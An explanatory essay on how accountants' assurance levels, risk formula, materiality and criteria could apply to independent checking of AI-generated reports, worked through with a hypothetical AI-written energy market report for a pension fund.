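# Verification and assurance standards for AI-generated outputs

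## What assurance is and how its levels differ

Assurance is work in which an independent party checks information that someone else has prepared and signs a written conclusion on it, so that other people can rely on the information with more confidence. The best-known kind is the audit of a company's accounts. Accountants also give assurance on greenhouse gas statements, compliance with laws and whether a company's internal controls work. They classify their work by how much confidence it entitles a reader to have. The levels, from lowest to highest, are no assurance, limited assurance and reasonable assurance. No standard offers absolute assurance, which would guarantee that no significant error remains.

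The scale has become relevant outside accounting because AI systems now produce reports, programs and proofs faster than people can check them. Suppose a consultancy has an AI system write a report on a regional energy market for a pension fund that is deciding whether to invest there. The report contains 2,000 claims that a person could check against a source, such as prices, dates, quotations and statements about what a regulator decided. At five minutes per claim, checking them all would take about 167 hours, or a little over four working weeks, for a report the system may have drafted in an afternoon. The fund probably can't wait a month for every such report, but it would be rash to assume that all 2,000 claims are right. It needs to know how much checking is enough and what statement a checker could honestly sign afterwards.

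In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the leading AI developers. They argue that AI development and deployment have outpaced the institutions meant to ensure that the technology works safely and as advertised. Of the four levels of assurance they describe for these audits, current practice reaches only the lowest, and they judge the top two not yet technically or organizationally feasible. The levels grade audits of whole companies, so they can't replace a scale for a single report.

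### The parts of an assurance engagement

The accountants' definitions come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for the profession worldwide. Its general standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued with a framework that explains the underlying ideas. The standard remains current, and the IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on the use of outside experts for engagements (jobs that a client and a provider have agreed on) beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

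Every assurance engagement involves at least three parties. The responsible party, the consultancy in the example, answers for the work under examination. The intended users, such as the pension fund, will rely on the result. The assurance provider, whom the IAASB calls the practitioner, is independent and signs the conclusion. The responsible party may be one of the intended users but never the only one. The responsible party, an intended user or someone else may hire the provider.

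The AI system is not in this list. The IAASB recommends that the responsible party acknowledge its responsibility in writing, which a program can't usefully do. The standard was written without language models in mind, but the natural reading is that responsibility stays with the organization that presents the output as its own.

The subject matter is the thing on which the provider concludes. The IAASB distinguishes a phenomenon, such as a company's emissions, from the information that results from measuring it, such as the company's emissions statement. The provider's conclusion concerns the statement. Similarly, a provider who examines the consultancy's report concludes on the report and gives no view on whether the energy market is a good place for the fund's money. The subject matter could also be a batch of outputs or the system that produces them, since the IAASB's framework explicitly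 allows systems and processes.

In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone other than the assurance provider does the measuring, as the consultancy has. In a direct engagement, the provider measures and publishes the result itself, as a laboratory might with a model's error rate.

Criteria are the benchmarks the provider uses to judge the subject matter. For the energy report, they might require every figure to match its cited source and every quotation to appear in its source word for word. "The report should be reliable" would be too vague to serve as a criterion. The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations because, without a stated benchmark, anyone can interpret the conclusion in their own way. It also requires that users have access to the criteria.

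The provider must also gather enough evidence of good enough quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB offers some rules of thumb, all with exceptions. Evidence from outside the responsible party is more reliable than evidence from inside it, direct observation is better than inference or hearsay, and documents are better than spoken accounts. These rules apply fairly well to AI outputs. A copy of a regulator's decision that the provider gets from the regulator is strong evidence for a claim about that decision. Asking the AI system whether its claim is true is like asking a company's managers whether their accounts are right. Auditors do ask managers this, but they also gather other evidence.

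The last part is a written report, in which the provider states the level of assurance, identifies the criteria, summarizes the work and gives a conclusion in the form that fits that level.

### From no assurance to reasonable assurance

Accountants do much useful work that carries no assurance. In a compilation, the accountant helps managers prepare and present information. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Related Services 4410 (Revised)* does not require the accountant to verify that what the managers supply is accurate or complete. The accountant must still read the finished product, propose a correction if they notice that it is misleading, and withdraw if the managers refuse the correction and withdrawal is possible. But the accountant does not search for errors, and the accountant's report expresses no opinion.

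Agreed-upon procedures, the other service without assurance, look much more like checking. The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) covers them for both financial and non-financial subjects. The client and the accountant agree in advance exactly what the accountant will do, then the accountant does it and reports the facts. For the energy report, the accountant might look up the source behind each of the 2,000 claims and report that 40 of the sources don't exist. The pension fund would then decide whether 40 missing sources make the report unusable, because the IAASB leaves all conclusions to the readers. The parties must also describe each procedure so that it has only one interpretation, so they could not include "check that the report is accurate" in the list.

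This service can involve more labour than a limited assurance engagement, but its provider does not take responsibility for deciding which checks are needed, add checks when something looks wrong, or commit to a conclusion.

Limited assurance is the lowest level of assurance. For company accounts, the provider carries out a review under the IAASB's *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* (2012); for other subjects, it can work under ISAE 3000. Limited assurance is defined by engagement risk, the chance that the provider signs a clean conclusion on work that contains a material error. An error is material if, alone or combined with others, it is large enough to change what a user would decide. The provider reduces this risk to a level that is acceptable in the circumstances but higher than reasonable assurance would allow. It must still do enough to raise users' confidence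 to a degree that is, in the IAASB's words, "clearly more than inconsequential".

Limited assurance ranges from a low minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two reports that both carry the label may rest on very different amounts of work. The IAASB therefore requires an informative summary of what the provider did, which is more important to users than the label.

Reasonable assurance is the level an audit provides. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines it as a "high, but not absolute, level of assurance", which the auditor reaches by gathering enough good evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. The standards don't define "acceptably low" as a percentage.

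The table compares the four services. It draws on IFAC's *Choosing the Right Service* (2020), a brochure for company managers, and on ISAE 3000 for subjects other than accounts.

| Service | Standard | Assurance | Main work | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | ISRS 4410 (Revised) | None | Helping managers prepare the information | A description of the accountant's role |
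| Agreed-upon procedures | ISRS 4400 (Revised) | None | Whatever the parties agreed in advance | A list of procedures and factual findings |
| Review | ISRE 2400 (Revised); ISAE 3000 (Revised) for other subjects | Limited | Mostly inquiries and analytical procedures | A conclusion in negative form: nothing found to suggest a material error |
| Audit | International Standards on Auditing; ISAE 3000 (Revised) for other subjects | Reasonable | Assessing the risks of material error and testing in response | An opinion in positive form |

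Analytical procedures, which compare figures with one another and with expected values, show how the two upper levels differ in practice. At the limited level, according to the IAASB, the provider may check only whether a trend points in a plausible direction. At the reasonable level, the expectation must be precise enough to expose a material error. For the energy report's claim that wholesale prices rose 14 per cent in a year, a provider giving limited assurance might confirm from a published index that prices went up, while one giving reasonable assurance would compute the rise from the underlying price series.

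At the limited level, the provider may also examine fewer items and, when a figure looks odd, accept a sensible explanation from its preparers. At the reasonable level, the provider must also evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls and confirm that they exist. It must test whether the controls work if it intends to rely on them, or if no other kind of test could give enough evidence. For an AI-written report, one such control might be automatically checking every quotation against its source before release.

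The work under examination is held to the same standards in limited and reasonable assurance. The IAASB holds materiality constant across the two levels because it depends on what users need. If a wrong price forecast would change the pension fund's decision, the error is material whether the fund has paid for a light check or a thorough one. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level are also unsuitable for the other. A provider that finds signs of a material error during a limited engagement must investigate until it can confirm or dismiss the suspicion, even if this takes it over budget. A provider that can't find enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to reclassify the engagement as limited.

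The scale stops short of certainty partly because of cost. The IAASB describes reducing engagement risk to zero as "very rarely attainable or cost beneficial", because providers test selectively, controls have limits, every stage requires judgment, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. "Very rarely" leaves room for exceptions, which may include computer-checked proofs, but the explanation fits most outputs. Even a provider who compared all 2,000 claims with their sources would depend on the sources being right and on its own staff staying attentive.

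With no assurance, the pension fund would receive a competently presented report or a list of facts about the report, and would have to judge for itself whether to trust the report. With limited assurance, it would have an independent provider's signed statement that a restricted set of checks revealed nothing to suggest a material error. With reasonable assurance, it would have a signed opinion that the report meets the stated criteria in all material respects, based on evidence strong enough to make a wrong opinion unlikely. Even then, some of the 2,000 claims could be false, as long as the false ones together would not change the fund's decision.

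### Checks that fall outside the scale

People mistake a developer's own testing for assurance more readily than any other check. The testing may be excellent, since a company that builds a report-writing system can run it on thousands of test cases, more than an outside provider is likely to run. But the company has an interest in the result, and outsiders usually see only what it chooses to publish. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework" and point to the practice's poor record in other industries. The test results can still be useful evidence. The IAASB lets a provider use the work of a company's internal auditors after weighing their competence, their objectivity and the discipline of their methods, and it seems sensible to treat a developer's test results the same way.

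AI researchers do not always use these terms as the IAASB does. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a mainly retrospective check of a system's results and "assurance" for a broader, constructive review that also covers how people built and ran the system. In the IAASB's terms, an audit is one kind of assurance engagement, and neither word implies help with improvements. Kim and colleagues prefer outside assessors because of conflicts of interest, but they think an organization could equally use their framework on its own systems, which would not be assurance by the IAASB's definition.

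A mark showing that AI produced some content differs from assurance because it identifies the content's origin without showing whether the content is right. For example, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for audit firms that build AI tools. The web version opens with a warning that an AI tool converted the page from a PDF, that no human has verified the conversion and that it may contain errors or omissions. Further down, a sentence about components other than language models appears twice in a row in slightly different words, the first time with its ending missing. The warning directs readers to the official PDF, but they can't tell from the warning whether the conversion introduced this fault or the PDF already contained it.

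The remaining check, and probably the most common, is the user's own quick read-through. The FRC sorts the faults of language models into fabricated information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. An attentive reader may well catch a contradiction between page 4 and page 30, or an argument that doesn't follow. But nothing on the page would show them that a regulatory decision with a plausible date was fabricated, or that something had been omitted. Accountants do a similar reading in a compilation, where a trained accountant who knows the client's business has to read the finished document before releasing it. The profession still classes the result as no assurance.

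## What reasonable assurance means when certainty is out of reach

A provider could follow every rule, sign an opinion that the energy report meets its criteria in all material respects, and still be wrong. Standard setters accept this. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023) is the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority's version of the international standard on the auditor's objectives. It states that the later discovery of a material error in audited accounts doesn't by itself show that the auditor did poor work. The test is whether the auditor carried out suitable procedures, gathered enough good evidence and wrote a report that fits the evidence.

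The reasons for stopping short of certainty are fairly good, and most of them apply to AI outputs too.

### The limits that rule out certainty

Most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A bank's letter confirming a company's balance makes the balance very likely to be right, but the bank may have made a mistake. Similarly, a provider checking the energy report may find that a regulator's website supports a claim about a tariff, but the website may be out of date.

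Judgement sets another limit, because managers have to estimate some of the figures in their accounts, and often a range of answers would be acceptable. IAASA notes that extra audit procedures can't remove this variability. If the energy report forecasts that demand will grow by 2 per cent a year, the provider can test whether the forecast follows from its assumptions and whether those assumptions are sensible, but it can't yet know whether demand will grow at that rate.

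Managers may also withhold information, on purpose or by accident, and people may work together to forge documents. Auditors have no legal power of search and no training in authenticating documents, and they may treat records as genuine unless they have a reason to doubt them. That rule suits accounting records, most of which are presumably genuine, but it is much less suited to AI-written reports because a language model can invent a convincing source without anyone intending to deceive. The provider therefore has another reason to get its copies of the sources from outside the consultancy.

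Auditors also have limited time and money. Information loses value as it ages, and people who use accounts expect an opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Auditors therefore can't assume every item is false until proved true, and they concentrate on the areas where they most expect material errors. But IAASA doesn't accept difficulty, time or cost in itself as a valid reason for skipping a procedure that has no alternative, or for settling for unpersuasive evidence.

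### What AI changes

AI helps most with the limits on time and money. A tool that retrieves each cited source and compares it with the claim could replace most of the 167 hours of manual checking, so the provider would no longer have to choose which claims to check.

The FRC warns that AI procedures may cover every item in a population but give less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional audit work would. It adds that comparing the two kinds of evidence numerically may be impossible, which leaves the comparison to professional judgement.

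Suppose exactly one of the 2,000 claims is materially wrong. A person who flawlessly checks 200 randomly chosen claims has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A tool that reads all 2,000 but misses one in five such errors has an 80 per cent chance. But if the error is an accurate quotation whose original context reverses its meaning, and the tool only compares wording, the tool's chance is close to zero however many claims it reads, while the person's is still 10 per cent. The FRC insists that the firm not overstate what an AI procedure shows and that the audit as a whole meet the standards, but it doesn't insist that the procedure be as persuasive as the one it replaces.

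AI helps less with the other limits. No amount of computing can show today whether a forecast is correct. A provider can use AI to search documents for signs of forgery, but a forger can use AI too.

In its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), a running list of technology issues it might act on, the IAASB asks whether its own account of these limits needs updating. In a preliminary review, IAASB staff found no descriptions that were inappropriate for today's technology. They want to look more closely, but the board gave the matter a low priority.

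### A formula for the risk that remains

Since some risk always remains, the provider has to decide how hard to look. Some auditors plan this with a formula:

engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the work contains a material error before anyone applies a control to it. For the energy report, it is the chance that the AI system's raw draft contains a material error. This risk depends on both the system and the task. A draft full of estimates and recent decisions is riskier than one that copies figures from a single official table.

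Control risk is the chance that the responsible party's controls fail to prevent the error, or to find and correct it in time. The consultancy's controls might include comparing quotations with their sources automatically and having an editor read the draft. Detection risk is the chance that the provider's checks miss any error that remains.

The IAASB separates these risks by who can influence them. The provider has no direct influence over inherent risk or control risk and can only assess them. It can lower detection risk by doing more work or better work, so it rearranges the formula to find out how much detection risk it can afford:

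detection risk = engagement risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

Suppose the provider will accept an engagement risk of 5 per cent. It assumes the worst about the AI draft and sets inherent risk at 100 per cent. It has tested the consultancy's controls and believes they miss half of all material errors, so it sets control risk at 50 per cent. Then 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10, so the provider's own checks can miss at most 10 per cent of the material errors that reach them. If the provider does not rely on the controls, it sets control risk at 100 per cent and its checks can miss at most 5 per cent, which usually means checking more claims.

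In 100 such reports, each with one material error in the AI draft, the consultancy's controls remove the error from 50. The provider finds the error in 45 of the rest and misses it in 5. If the consultancy corrects the 45 errors found, all 100 reports receive a clean opinion, and 5 of those opinions are wrong. If it refuses, the provider signs only 55 clean opinions, and the same 5 wrong ones are 9 per cent of them. The formula gives 5 per cent in both cases because it divides the number of wrong opinions by the number of reports. The pension fund, which has received a clean opinion, would care more about the share of clean opinions that are wrong.

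The formula also leaves out the opposite risk, that the provider objects to sound work. IAASA describes this risk as ordinarily insignificant in an audit. Automated checking may make it a practical nuisance. A tool that wrongly flags 5 per cent of 2,000 correct claims produces 100 false alarms, which take time to clear, but they don't raise engagement risk.

### Objections to the formula

IAASA and the IAASB both treat the assessment of these risks as professional judgement rather than precise measurement, so the percentages are less exact than they look. In the example, the provider believed control risk was 50 per cent. If it is really 80 per cent, the same plan carries an engagement risk of 8 per cent, not the 5 per cent recorded in the provider's file.

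The more important objection for AI is that the factors aren't independent. Multiplying them gives the right answer only if detection risk is the provider's miss rate on errors that have already got past the consultancy's controls. A provider is more likely to know its miss rate on errors in general, and errors that get past the controls may be harder to find.

Suppose 100 drafts contain one material error each. Half of the errors are wrong figures, which are easy to catch, and half are misleading quotations, which are hard to catch. The controls catch every wrong figure and no misleading quotation, so control risk is 50 per cent. In a trial on all 100 errors, the provider's method missed 10, all of them misleading quotations. That suggests a detection risk of 10 per cent, so the formula gives an engagement risk of 5 per cent. The true engagement risk is 10 per cent, because only the 50 misleading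 quotations reach the provider, which misses 10 of them.

Errors could overlap even more than this when AI checks AI. If the consultancy and the provider use the same model in the same way to check for errors, the second check may find almost none of the errors the first one missed, and engagement risk in the example would approach 50 per cent. The FRC suggests having different models review each other's work because their abilities and biases may differ. That should help, but different models can still miss the same errors.

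Inherent risk and control risk are also hard to separate when an AI system checks its own citations before it finishes a draft. The provider could treat that check as part of the system, which lowers inherent risk, or as a control, which lowers control risk, but it must not do both. If it sets each factor at 50 per cent because of the same check, the formula allows the provider's own tests to miss 20 per cent of errors, instead of the 10 per cent allowed when the check is counted once.

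Auditors have also struggled with this boundary. Their standards used to refer mostly to a combined assessment of the two risks, and required a separate assessment of inherent risk only for accounting estimates. *Summary of Conforming Amendments SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, from Singapore's institute of chartered accountants (ISCA), shows in its marked-up text that the separate assessment is now a general requirement.

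The formula is worth using in a planning file, but printing "95 per cent assurance" in a signed report would be much harder to justify. IAASA mentions a mathematical model only as something that some auditors find useful for planning. Auditors may express the risks in percentages or in words, and IAASA considers sound assessments more important than the method. The objections do not change the basic relationship in the formula, which is that the more likely an error is, the more persuasive the provider's evidence must be. Writing the numbers down also forces the provider to show how heavily it relies on the consultancy's controls, and a colleague can then ask where the 50 per cent came from.

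### Which errors are material

All three factors concern only material errors, so the calculation depends on what counts as material. An error is material if its size, its nature or both could change a user's decision. Auditors aren't responsible for finding errors that are not material.

An error's size is the easier test of whether it matters. If the energy report values the regional market at €4.0 billion and the correct figure is €4.1 billion, the pension fund would probably make the same decision, but it probably wouldn't if the correct figure were €400 million.

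An error can be material by nature even if it affects only a tiny share of the claims. Suppose the report states that the regulator has approved a tariff that it has only proposed. That is one wrong claim in 2,000, but the investment might depend on it. A fabricated quotation from an energy minister could matter even if the fund doesn't care what the minister thinks, because it would give the fund a reason to doubt the other quotations.

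The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements too. Even if all 2,000 claims are true, the report could still be materially wrong because it leaves out a pending law that would cap prices. A provider who checks only the listed claims will miss this error.

Small errors can also add up. The IAASB's rules require the provider to consider whether uncorrected errors are material individually or in the aggregate. This is especially relevant to AI systems with several components. The FRC describes an "amplification risk", in which an insignificant error from one component grows as the same component or others process it further. If a system converts currencies slightly wrongly at an early step, 60 prices in the energy report might each be a little too high. No single error would change the fund's decision, but together they could make a poor market look profitable, because they wouldn't partly cancel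 out as unrelated errors of the same size would.

Materiality depends on what users need, so the provider should ask the pension fund, if it can, which errors would change its decision. Auditors of published accounts usually have to imagine a broad group of readers. The guidance for auditors may soon change, because the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024–2027* (2026) schedules a revision of ISA 320, the audit standard on materiality, to begin in 2027.

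### Why "acceptably low" has no number

The 5 per cent in the worked example was an assumption, because the standards set no percentage. For subjects other than accounts, the IAASB qualifies "acceptably low" with "in the circumstances of the engagement" and notes that a provider cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. A provider may therefore put percentages on the parts of the formula, but it has no official total to aim for.

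There are good reasons to leave the number out. A single figure would have to suit both a small charity and a global bank, and the provider would reach it by multiplying judgements. But without a number, two providers can sign the same wording after accepting quite different risks, say 1 per cent and 10 per cent, and the reader has no direct way to tell them apart.

Anyone defining assurance for AI systems faces the same choice. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's principles for AI, defines assurance as grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks. Deciding what is "sufficient" or "unacceptable" takes as much judgement as deciding what is "acceptably low".

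Engineers sometimes try to quantify assurance. The approach in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) is to choose a measurable property of a component, such as a sensor's accuracy, and use the uncertainty of the measurement to express the level of assurance. This makes sense for a component that repeats one narrow task, but there is much less to measure in a single report on an energy market.

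When a consultancy's AI system writes hundreds of similar reports, the system's past error rates could give the assurance provider a factual basis for assessing inherent risk. The auditor of one company's annual accounts seldom has such a basis. However, it would weaken each time the developer changed the model.

### Whether cheaper technology raises the standard

If providers stop short of certainty partly because checking costs money, they should check more when the cost falls. By this argument, a provider that checked 100 of the 2,000 claims may have done reasonable work when each check took a person five minutes. The same work is harder to call reasonable once a tool can read all the claims cheaply.

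The IAASB's catalog notes that technology may let auditors obtain more persuasive evidence, which could raise people's expectations of what reasonable assurance is. The issue first appeared in the May 2025 version with a low priority. In November 2025, the IAASB kept it at low priority and planned only to gather more information, including from academics. A later third edition adds five topics, including crypto-assets, cybersecurity threats and possible new kinds of assurance engagement, according to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*.

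The board counters that how an auditor obtains evidence doesn't change the objective, which is still to reduce risk to an acceptably low level. Cheaper technology also changes the work under examination. The IAASB expects companies' use of new technologies to create new challenges for their auditors, and something similar could happen with AI-written reports. Suppose better tools cut a provider's detection risk from 10 per cent to 5, while consultancies start using AI for harder reports and inherent risk rises from 40 per cent to 80. With no reliance on controls, engagement risk stays at 4 per cent, so the reader is no safer despite the better tools.

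The argument seems right that the work must change, but wrong that the definition must change too. The phrase "acceptably low in the circumstances" already allows for changes in what is feasible, so expectations can rise without a new definition. There is a precedent in how auditors deal with fraud. According to the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), the board strengthened auditors' responsibilities partly to match "evolving public expectations", for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The aim is still reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement due to fraud.

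Technology will probably follow the same route. The IAASB gives low priority to the meaning of reasonable assurance, but high priority to whether auditors should have to determine if they need technology to meet their objectives. Some audits may require it. People the board consulted gave the example of companies that trade crypto-assets, whose auditors may need software that reads the blockchain to verify sales and purchases. The board has also proposed updating its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures for a more automated environment. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, according to Accounting Today's *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*.

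Work can meet a higher standard without every tool being nearly perfect. The FRC says a firm may accept a higher risk of deficient output from an AI tool if the expected audit risk is still lower than with other procedures. A good audit may therefore use a tool that misses one error in five, provided the auditor knows roughly what kinds of errors it misses and checks for them another way.

### When a single error could be catastrophic

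The idea of reasonable assurance developed for financial accounts, where a company can usually correct a mistake and publish new figures. Suppose instead that an AI system writes the program that closes a gas pipeline's emergency valve. Almost any error that stops the valve from closing is material, and correcting the program afterwards can't undo an explosion. An engagement risk of 5 per cent, which the pension fund might accept, would be far too high here.

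The risk grows with the number of programs. If a provider gives clean opinions on 100 such programs and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a dangerous error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent per program still leaves a chance of nearly 10 per cent across the 100.

An "acceptably low" risk can be much lower than 5 per cent. In its guidance on limited assurance, the IAASB explains that users generally need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences, and that in some cases only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them. A provider could extend this reasoning and require a risk of one in a million for the valve. But the accountants' scale has no named level above reasonable, so the opinion on the valve would carry the same label as the opinion on the energy report. Even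 if the work were excellent, the person deciding whether to install the program couldn't tell from the label how low the risk was.

The provider would also need evidence strong enough to support such a low risk, and ordinary checking may not supply it. In an assurance case, a developer supports a claim such as "the valve always closes when pressure exceeds the limit" with an argument based on evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the safety of computer systems, propose a stricter form of this argument in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Every step must be deductive, which means that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. They acknowledge that this can require extra evidence. Deductive steps move doubt out of the reasoning and into the supporting claims, where an independent checker can look for it.

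The objection is a stronger argument against the label than against the method. A provider can still divide up the risk, set a far lower target and refuse to sign if it can't meet that target. Under the auditing standard, an auditor who can't obtain reasonable assurance, and for whom a qualified opinion would not be enough, must decline to give an opinion or withdraw where the law allows. The IAASB also lets a provider give separate conclusions, at different levels of assurance, on different aspects of the same work. If the valve program came with 200 pages of AI-written documentation, a provider could give limited assurance on the documentation and leave the program to people with stronger methods.

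## Deciding what to check, against what criteria and to what level

Before checking any sources, an assurance provider has to decide, in order, what its conclusion will cover, which criteria the work must meet, and how much risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptable. Nobody can write criteria for work they haven't identified, and there is little point in setting a strict limit on that risk if nobody can test the criteria.

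### One report, a batch or the system

Suppose the consultancy uses its AI system to write 300 reports a year, each with 2,000 claims. A provider could examine the pension fund's report, all 300 reports as a batch, or the system that writes them.

A conclusion on the fund's own report is the most useful to the fund, but it covers only that report, and the next client has to pay for the same work again. A batch conclusion spreads the cost, but it describes 600,000 claims together and may not be accurate for any single report. If 3,000 of the claims are wrong, the batch has an error rate of 0.5 per cent. There could be 10 wrong claims in every report, or 300 in each of 10 reports and none in the other 290, perhaps because the system handles one country's data badly. In the second case, 15 per cent of the claims in each of those 10 reports would be wrong, even though the error rate stated for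 the batch was correct.

Only a conclusion about the system can cover reports that don't exist yet. The conclusion may be about the system's measured performance, as when a firm certifies a tool for one stated use, or about the controls that people operate around the system.

*Can We Truly Audit AI?*, by the US accounting and consulting firm LBMC, argues that outside auditors can give reasonable assurance on an organization's controls over generative AI, but not on what the AI produces, because the output can vary. An auditor could still confirm that nobody can tamper with the prompt, or that staff reviewed the output as the company's rules require. The controls LBMC describes include staff training, access restrictions, supplier vetting and approval of software changes.

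LBMC's argument against reasonable assurance for AI output goes too far. The firm describes reasonable assurance as having enough evidence that a statement is free from *material* misstatement, but rules it out for AI because an auditor couldn't be sure that the output is "void of misstatements". That would be absolute assurance, which auditors don't give on human work either. Variation is also less of a problem than it seems, because the report the fund received stays the same even if the system would write a different one the next time someone ran it.

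A provider can check an output against clear criteria without knowing how the AI system works or whether it would give the same answer tomorrow. If the system adds up 400 invoices, the provider can add them up again. If it cites 2,000 sources, the provider can look them up, though this is tedious. If it writes a mathematical proof in a suitable formal language, a program can check every step.

LBMC's position is much stronger for output that people use before anyone could check it. A customer service chatbot may give thousands of answers a day, and no provider can examine next month's answers now, so the only evidence available in advance is about the system. The position is also fairly strong for output that has no clear criteria to check it against.

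But assurance on controls can easily mislead a reader who wants to know whether the output is right. The consultancy could protect its prompt, train its staff and have an editor sign off every report, and a provider could truthfully conclude that these controls operated as described. The editor might still have missed a fabricated tariff decision. Good controls lower only one factor in the formula for engagement risk, so the fund would still want someone to test the report itself.

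A sensible rule is to choose the subject matter closest to the user's decision. For example, a fund making one investment needs a conclusion on one report. A client that subscribes to weekly reports may get more from a conclusion on the system that produces them, with some reports tested each month.

The provider also has to set the limits of the subject matter. For example, it could cover the report's statements about past events and exclude its forecasts. That can be reasonable, but the IAASB requires an assurance engagement to have a rational purpose. If the fund will invest mainly because of the demand forecast, a signed conclusion on everything else could do more harm than good, because the fund may forget that the signature doesn't cover the forecast.

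### What makes criteria suitable

Accounting standards supply the criteria for checking company accounts. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from the law or from a recognized expert body that follows an open process, unless something suggests otherwise. No such standards exist for a market report written by AI, so the parties have to write their own criteria. ISAE 3000 requires those criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

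Relevant criteria produce information that helps users decide. A rule that every price must have two decimal places would be easy to check but almost useless to the fund. Criteria are complete if work that meets them omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. If the only criterion were that quotations match their sources, a report with accurate quotations and invented prices would pass.

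Criteria are reliable if different providers applying them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. "The source supports the claim" leaves room for inconsistency, because one checker may accept a source that implies the claim while another insists on an explicit statement. The provider can test this by giving two checkers the same 100 claims. If they disagree on 15, the criterion needs tightening, perhaps to "the source states the same figure for the same year, region and unit".

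Neutral criteria are free from bias. Suppose the consultancy proposes that a claim should pass if at least one published source supports it. On a disputed question, such as how fast solar costs will fall, the AI system could cite the most optimistic source every time and still pass. A neutral version would require the report to mention credible sources that disagree. Finally, users must be able to understand the result. A pension trustee can understand "the quotation appears word for word in the source", but probably not "the claim and the source have an embedding similarity above 0.85".

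The tests can conflict. Word-for-word matching is about as reliable as a criterion can be, but an exact quotation can still mislead. The IAASB leaves the relative importance of the tests to professional judgement. For the energy report, it is practical to use several criteria, some narrow enough for a program to apply and others that need a person who knows the market.

### Turning kinds of fault into criteria

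The FRC's five kinds of deficient output are a good starting point for these criteria because none is specific to auditing. The table turns each into a criterion for the energy report.

| Kind of fault | Criterion | How to test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: fabricated information | Every cited source exists and contains the figure, date or quotation attributed to it | Get the source from its publisher and compare | A real source that is itself wrong |
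| Distortion: misrepresented meaning, emphasis or implications | The claim keeps the source's conditions, dates and degree of certainty | Read the passage around the cited words | A slant spread thinly over many claims |
| Inconsistency: contradictions within the report, or unexplained ones with earlier output | The same quantity has the same value throughout, and the report explains any change from last year's edition | Extract all the figures and compare them | A wrong figure repeated consistently |
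| Faulty reasoning: unsupported or illogical conclusions | Each conclusion follows from evidence and assumptions that the report states | Redo the calculations and reconstruct the argument | An assumption that everyone shares and nobody states |
| Omission: missing information that should be there | The report covers every topic and type of event on a list agreed in advance | Compare the report with an independent list | Anything missing from the list too |

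A program can do some of the checking. The FRC's examples of fixed rules that a firm can impose on an AI system's output include requirements to cite sources, keep figures within plausible ranges and keep numbers consistent with one another. Such rules would catch a demand figure of 40 terawatt-hours on page 4 that becomes 400 on page 30, but not a change from "the regulator may approve the tariff" to "the regulator is expected to approve the tariff".

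One sentence can also break more than one criterion. If the report cites a real decision for a tariff that the decision never mentions, one checker might call that a hallucination and another a distortion. The claim fails either way, but if the provider plans to count each kind of error separately, it should write a rule for borderline cases before it starts.

### Why omissions are harder to test

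Omissions are harder to find than false statements because there is no text for the checker to look up. They are also harder to measure. The provider knows how many statements it has checked, so it can report that 12 of 2,000 are wrong, but it can't report what share of the relevant facts is missing without knowing how many relevant facts there are.

This is manageable when the source is a short document. In one worked example, the FRC imagines an audit firm that uses an AI tool to summarize a company's board minutes. The firm prompts the tool to include any matter of uncertain relevance, and still requires the auditor to read the minutes. The firm considers building a more complex system that might make this reading unnecessary, but decides that the quality would be too uncertain with the models then available and that having a person read the minutes is more efficient.

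Nobody can do the same for the energy report, because its source is effectively everything published about the market. But the provider can form its own view before reading the report. The FRC suggests this for AI-generated lists of audit risks, where the auditor can draw up a separate list and compare the two.

The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many items both lists omit. Suppose the report describes 90 important market developments. An analyst working for the provider, who hasn't seen the report, lists 40, of which 36 are in the report. The report therefore includes 90 per cent of the analyst's items. If it includes the same share of all important developments, there are about 90 ÷ 0.90 = 100 of them, so the report omits about 10. Four of these are on the analyst's list, which leaves an estimated six that are on neither list. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate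 the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, which they rarely are. The analyst and the AI system will both tend to find the developments that made headlines, so their lists will overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate of omissions will be too low. It will be lower still if the analyst builds the list with a similar AI model.

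Whether a missing item counts as an omission also depends on the task. The FRC describes a tool that finds and summarizes leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes its output for a full summary of the contracts might never look for other obligations in them, even though the tool omitted nothing it was asked to find. The criteria for the energy report should therefore state its intended coverage, such as "all price regulations in force or before parliament on 1 June".

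### Work that has no suitable criteria

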